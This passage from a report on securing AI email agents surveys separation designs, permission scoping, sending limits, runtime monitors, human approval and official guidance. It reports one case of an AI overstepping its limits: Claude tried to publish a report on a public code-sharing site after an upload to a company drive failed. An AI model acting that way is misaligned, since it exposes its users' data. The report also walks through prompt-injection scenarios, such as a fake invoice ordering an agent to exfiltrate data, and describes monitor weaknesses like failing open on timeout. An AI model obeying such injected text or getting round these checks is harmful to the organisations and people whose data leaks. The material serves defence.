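TACIT had little effect on ordinary work. On a customer-service benchmark, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better when writing Scala than when calling tools in the usual way. On a set of real software faults, MiniMax fixed 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent without it. At most 8 per cent of the customer-service programs needed a second attempt because the compiler rejected them. The library is about 1,000 lines of code, which an organisation can reuse across agents.

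The harder question for an email agent is what to seal. If the organisation seals the whole mailbox, the agent can summarise it for its user but can't choose its next action based on a message's content, or put anything from the mailbox in a reply, unless the organisation adds a trusted way to release text. If the organisation leaves the mailbox open, hostile messages can influence the agent, and TACIT only prevents it from exceeding the permissions it already has.

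### Permissions that change with the task

An organisation could also keep the agent's design and give it fewer tools for each task. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes three filters that every permission must pass. First, the agent's department sets the maximum permissions it can have. Second, a classifier reads the user's request and predicts which permissions the task needs, so an engineering agent asked to summarise an internal page receives only the permission to read such pages. Third, fixed rules block forbidden combinations. For example, if the first two filters would let an agent both read the company database and send external email or make web requests, the rule removes the permission to communicate externally.

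As under Meta's rule, a deceived agent can't use a permission it lacks. The classifier is the weak point, because an attacker who can influence the wording of the task may get it to grant more permissions. Even then, the department's maximum and the forbidden combinations apply.

This design is less suited to tasks whose needs become clear only as the work proceeds. An engineer's agent may start by reading a fault report, then find that it has to inspect the source code and run a program. Because the classifier received only the original request, the system must either interrupt the work or grant generous permissions from the start. The combination rule also blocks legitimate work, such as sending a database result to another of the company's own systems by web request, unless it distinguishes internal addresses from external ones.

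Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the complete system against attacks. The published work is a set of 600 invented requests from six departments, which a language model labelled with the permissions each one needs. One human reviewer both labelled 60 of these requests and settled the disagreements with the model's labels. After that, the model's labels were judged exactly right for 85 per cent of the 60, and its mistakes were mostly missing permissions, which are safer than excess ones.

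The exercise also shows how permissions grow. In the first version, 46 labels exceeded the department's maximum. Noyan reduced this to three, partly by clarifying the policy and partly by raising the maximums. One change allowed agents in engineering, security and data analysis to read email, because those departments routinely receive it from outside. That is realistic, but it gives outsiders a way to reach those agents. The forbidden pairs Noyan describes don't include reading email and sending it externally, although an agent that can do both has all three capabilities. Forbidding that pair would rule out most email agents.

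### What separation costs, and a reply

FIDES gives the clearest measurement of how much work is lost to the restrictions, because Costa and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-4o, with and without them. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
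| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded against either agent with policies. This protection reduced the number of tasks FIDES completed by about a fifth for office tasks and around half for banking and Slack tasks. Adding policies to an ordinary agent reduced task completion much more in three of the four areas, since reading almost anything made the agent's whole context untrusted.

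Both parts of that result may make FIDES look better than it is. The researchers labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, but an organisation facing unknown attackers couldn't be as certain of labelling the right fields. They also used office tasks to refine the planning model's instructions, so the office score may be a little high.

Some of the failures come from the model and should become rarer as models improve. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of variables or read something it didn't need. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent. But Costa and colleagues found that most failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids however good the model is.

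The choice of model also affects comparisons between designs. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo with the two models for which they quote CaMeL's results. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81 per cent of the office tasks and TACIT 53 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 54 per cent of the office tasks and TACIT 51 per cent, but CaMeL completed only 1 per cent of the travel tasks and TACIT 64 per cent. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' results as comparable, but some of the differences are very large. Each system let through one attack out of 963 with o4-mini and none with Gemini.

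Losses of this size support the objection that strict separation removes much of what makes an agent useful. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that such defences reduced completed tasks by up to 30 per cent in earlier work and also use more tokens, which cost money. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because benchmarks let the unprotected agent act without asking, while cautious products already stop and ask before each consequential action. They think it is better to ask how much an agent can safely do without a person.

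Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, therefore counted how often each agent would need a person's approval. The ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action, while the protected ones asked only when an action would break a policy. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent. Across all the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

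Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and completed 59.1 per cent without approval. It takes the policies into account when planning, so it can avoid plans that would break them, and it must justify reading untrusted text before doing so. It can also ask the user to vouch for an entire email. If a trusted colleague sends a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. But if the user vouches for a hostile email, the protection no longer applies to anything the agent does with it.

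With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and completed 73 per cent of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 76 per cent. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse websites, Prudentia stopped every attack, needed no approvals and took about as many steps as an ordinary agent. It also completed at least as many tasks, apparently because the planted text had distracted the ordinary agent. However, it was easy to keep the capabilities apart in these tasks, because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post and the agent never had to read what other people had written.

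How far this answers the objection depends on what an organisation would do otherwise. If its staff already approve every email the agent sends, separation can save them work as well as protect them. If it would have let the agent send email unattended, separation improves security but the agent completes fewer tasks. The approval counts also come from runs without attacks, and were calculated on the assumption that a person would approve the right actions. Kolluri and colleagues add that policies of this kind can replace approvals only where the approvals are meant to stop attackers. An agent may still misread a harmless request and email the wrong customer, and labels on the data would not reveal the mistake.

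## Limits on sending, human approval and runtime checks

Few organisations can buy an agent with these designs built in. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, found no mainstream agent framework that had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. It advises security teams to assume that an attacker will at some point control the model, and to limit the damage with controls outside the model. For an agent that has to keep all three capabilities, these controls can restrict where data goes, require a person to approve messages, or use software to check each action before it runs.

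### Restricting who can receive a message

The tightest restriction is a fixed recipient. The builder enters the address when setting up the tool, and the model can write only the message. This suits an agent that sends its owner a daily summary. A list of approved recipients allows more kinds of work, but a hijacked agent can send data to anyone on the list. The agent can also harm the organisation without writing to an outsider, as in the fake-invoice campaign that asked agents to forward a bill to the company's own accounts department.

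An agent that answers strangers also needs limits on what its replies can contain, as Zenity's test of a customer-service agent showed. McKerchar describes a general way to set such limits, the sealed tool. The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program holds the password and makes the request in a fixed format. A sealed tool for invoices might accept only an invoice number, look up the supplier's address itself and send a standard confirmation. The agent could no longer write messages freely, and somebody would have to define a tool for every kind of message. McKerchar found no single project that offered the whole arrangement.

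Recipient limits cover only the mail tool, but an organisation can apply the same idea to all network traffic by listing the destinations the agent may contact. McKerchar thinks a comprehensive list can remove the three-capability combination altogether, but it conflicts with tasks such as web research and needs updating for each new service. An easier first step is to log the agent's traffic, then add alerts for large uploads and for connections to newly registered sites. Software can also scan outgoing traffic for passwords and access keys, which have recognisable formats, though a confidential paragraph would be harder to detect.

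An agent may try another way to send data out even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it, which a limit on the email tool would not have done.

### Draft-only mail

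An agent with draft-only mail access can write a message but can't send it. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* describes a connector that lets an agent search and read mail, change labels and create drafts. The connector has no sending tool, so the user has to open the draft in Gmail and send it.

This blocks unattended theft by email, but the user may still send a bad draft. The agent may also have tools from other suppliers that can contact the internet, and a hijacked agent could use the labelling tools to make a message harder to find. An assessor should also check what the agent's login permits, because it may allow more than the listed tools do. Google advises users not to have an agent process email from unverified sources, but following that advice would exclude much of the work in a sales or support mailbox.

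*Hardened Google Workspace MCP*, the documentation for a community-made connector, describes a stricter limit. The developers removed the sending tool and also the tool for creating mail filters, because a filter could automatically forward incoming mail to an outsider. Nobody would have a draft to review, and the forwarding would continue after the session ended.

Anthropic, by contrast, has removed a limit on sending. Its Gmail connector could not send email until August 2026, according to 9to5Google, but it can now send, reply and forward. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reports that the change prompted many complaints from users worried that emails would go out without their seeing them.

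Whether the user sees a message before it is sent depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before sending by default, except in Auto mode. In Auto mode it can send without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that from the following week Auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A small firm that accepted the connector in September because a person approved every email should therefore check that this is still true.

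Through the connector, Claude can also share Google Drive files and manage a calendar event's guest list, and either action can give information to an outsider. The tool list in Anthropic's *Gmail* includes creating filters, so an assessor should test whether those filters can forward mail. Google's instructions explain how to connect its own draft-only server to Claude, so two employees using the same model and mail service could have different ways to send information out.

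### Switching off outbound features

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" several features an attacker could use to extract data, and that most users do not need it. OpenAI announced the mode in February 2026 and was extending it to personal and small-business accounts by 5 June, as Willison (2026) noted with approval in *OpenAI Help*.

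With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so an attacker's server never receives a request with private data in its address. OpenAI's document *Lockdown Mode* lists the other restrictions. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web. Agent mode and deep research, a feature for long research tasks, are off. Users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, and ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis.

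In this mode, a hostile instruction can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. Data can also still get out, because users can share conversations and the coding agent Codex keeps its network access. On a personal account, the user can turn the mode off for a single chat.

Connected apps are the largest gap in Lockdown Mode for an organisation. On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks app actions that conflict with its protections. In a company-managed workspace, it does not automatically disable every app, and the administrator decides which actions remain available. A company could therefore turn on Lockdown Mode and leave an app that sends email enabled.

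OpenAI advises administrators to judge each action by who could see its result. Reading from a trusted app is lower risk because it leaves nothing for an outsider to see, though the agent may read data that is later stolen. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI recommends against it unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker could not see the effect. An email tool that can send to any address would fail that test. The same test works well for other products because it also covers calendar invitations, shared documents and public support tickets.

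| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipient | Email to an address the attacker chooses | Web requests, images, links and other tools |
| Approved recipients | Email to anyone not on the list | Anyone on the list, including hijacked accounts, and the other exits above |
| Draft-only mail | Email that no person has sent | Drafts the user sends without noticing a problem, other tools |
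| Blocking outside images | Requests made when an answer appears | Links the user clicks, generated files, running code |
| Lockdown Mode, personal account | Live browsing, web images, conflicting app actions | Shared conversations, Codex, chats in which the user turns it off |
| Lockdown Mode, managed workspace | Live browsing, web images | Any app action the administrator has enabled, shared conversations, Codex |

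The evidence for these limits comes mainly from how they work, which an organisation can test directly. Google and OpenAI give no figures for how many attacks their restrictions stop. ReLeak shows why relying on any one limit is risky, since Copilot had three separate ways for data to leave.

### Microsoft's check before each action

Microsoft offers a control that leaves the agent's tools in place and judges each planned use of them. In January 2026, Microsoft illustrated it with a finance agent built in Copilot Studio for a fictional company. The agent handles everything that arrives in an invoice mailbox. It records payment details in the customer database, sends the sender a confirmation and answers questions from a finance policy file. In the scenario:

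1. An outsider's email arrives and starts the agent without any action by an employee.
2. The email looks like an invoice, but it also contains instructions to find unrelated sensitive information and send it to the attacker.
3. The agent adds two steps to its plan, a search of its internal knowledge and an email containing the results.
4. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends the planned action to Microsoft Defender, with the search terms, the results of earlier steps and details of the email that started the run.
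5. Defender judges the search to be unsafe and blocks it. Copilot Studio logs the attempt, and the security team receives an alert.

Stopping the search is better than stopping only the email, because the private data then never enters the model's context window. In Microsoft's second scenario, a malicious employee plants instructions in a shared document that lead the agent to read a confidential file the employee cannot open. Defender stops the agent when it tries to email the contents to an outside address. But the model has already read the file, and the agent could still leak the contents through a channel that Defender doesn't check.

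A fixed rule, by contrast, might bar any run started by outside email from searching internal files. This would stop the attack however the attacker worded the message, but it would also stop the agent from answering a supplier's question about payment terms. Defender can allow the supplier's question and block the attacker's search, provided it can tell them apart.

Microsoft's scenarios explain the mechanism but include no detection rate and no count of legitimate actions blocked by mistake. The first scenario is also a fairly easy case, since the search has nothing to do with invoices. The emails that worked best for Wu and colleagues would be a much harder test, because they made the attacker's action look like part of the user's task.

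When Microsoft introduced the check as a preview in September 2025, it could also fail if the monitoring system was too slow. The system had one second to respond, and if it didn't, the agent treated the action as approved and continued. An overloaded monitor would have left the agent running without the check. Organisations should find out whether their current version still behaves this way, and what happens to the agent if the monitor is unavailable.

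Customers can connect another company's monitor instead of Defender. Copilot Studio then sends that company the user's request, the chat history and the values for each tool, and the customer cannot leave any of these out. A control meant to keep data inside the organisation therefore adds an outside recipient, whose storage and security also need assessment.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Meta's Agents Rule of Two calls for supervision when an agent has all three properties, and a person's approval is the most familiar form. To judge an email, the reviewer needs roughly the information that Defender receives:

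- the full address of every recipient, with a warning if the address is new or outside the organisation;
- the exact text, the attachments and the destination of every link;
- the request that led to the message, and the emails or files that its contents came from.

The software should take the first two from the pending tool call, not from the agent's description of it, because a hijacked model can describe a theft as a routine reply. The third matters because an email can look normal and still quote another customer's contract. Anthropic says that Claude's responses cite the emails and documents it used, with links where available, so a careful reviewer can check them.

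The approval also has to apply to that particular message. McKerchar recommends that a person confirm each sensitive action with a passkey or similar device, so that the agent cannot fake the approval or reuse an old one. A simpler option is a bot in the company's chat system that issues a unique code for each request. These measures show that someone approved the message, but that person may not have read it.

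### How readily people approve

A human reviewer may know things that are unavailable to a rule or detector, for example that a customer has asked for a contract or that the finance director never writes in that tone. Approval can also catch innocent mistakes, such as an accurate reply addressed to the wrong customer, which controls aimed at attackers would probably let through.

But people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In Anthropic's data from its coding agent, users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users had stopped reading. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, perhaps because they found a plan easier to judge than a single command,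 or because they wanted a different plan.

Anthropic's controlled study is stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

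Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Asking people less often would therefore not be enough unless the requests also became easier to judge.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee sending real customer data. An email is also easier to read than a computer command, and many office workers could spot a strange recipient. But the commands were obviously dangerous, while a good attacker would make an email look ordinary. The study gives reason to doubt that routine approval offers much protection, but its percentages do not apply to email.

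McKerchar proposes approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person about rare, irreversible ones. Email fits neither category well, because agents send it frequently and it can't be reliably recalled. The organisation therefore has to divide messages further. For example, it could let the agent send standard confirmations to known customers, but require approval for any message that goes to a new address or includes an attachment. The reviewer would then see fewer requests, and the reason for each would be clear. Kolluri and colleagues found that designs that track where data came from can reduce the number of requests further.

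### Replacing the reviewer with software

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from its study and now has software make most of these decisions. In Auto mode, a classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that send data outside the user's environment. In Claude Code, the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

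In the study, the classifier alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused six that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 and missed the other 110. A second reviewer who misses most problems adds little, even if the process looks more careful.

The classifier's record against deliberate attacks is less clear. The safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier then missed 7 per cent of Apollo's attacks, down from 12 per cent. It also improved on the attacks Apollo had kept hidden from Anthropic, so the gain did not come only from tuning it to known examples.

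Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in Auto mode. But even without the classifier or any approval step, the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent, or about two in 2,160 attempts. A fall from two to zero is too small to show that the classifier helped. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. With full access, 19.03 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was used. A runtime check can therefore stop a large share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, though this one missed nearly a third of them.

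Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the newer models or their reviewers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. All these tests were of coding agents or browsing, so the error rate of Auto mode on Gmail is unknown.

### What public bodies advise

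The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. One of its examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

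The agencies say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's consent. They advise considering a checkpoint wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, for example when data would leave the network. They also recommend separate agents for reading and acting, filters for hostile prompts and continuous monitoring. In uncertain situations, they say, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Microsoft's preview instead let the agent continue when its monitor failed to answer in time.

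Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, had already published David C's advice on prompt injection in December 2025. The measure he emphasises most is ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model has read. He also repeats a principle from an online discussion involving Willison, that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then search internal files, which is the fixed rule that would have stopped the attack on Microsoft's finance agent.

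David C warns against filters that look for known hostile phrases and against any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection. He does see a use for monitoring, because attackers usually need several attempts and a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. He also suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a task if the organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

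NIST has so far offered less practical direction. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked for comments on securing agents, which might inform later technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). In November, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft classification of attacks and defences, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents. It is meant to establish common terms for future standards and guides, so an organisation cannot yet use it as a finished set of requirements for an email agent.

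The public bodies and the vendors agree on a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their protections leave some risk, which is also David C's starting point. OpenAI disables features in Lockdown Mode, which matches his preference for restrictions that do not depend on the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, take a similar position. They regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend blocking every action the organisation has not explicitly allowed.

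The agencies and Anthropic differ more on which work is suitable for an agent. The joint guidance advises organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work. Few organisations could call a business mailbox non-sensitive, so the guidance, read literally, would exclude most of the email agents that vendors now sell. The agencies also want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Anthropic has made unattended action the default for many customers, arguing that its software makes fewer mistakes than a tired person. Its coding study supports that comparison but doesn't address the agencies' more basic advice about sensitive work.
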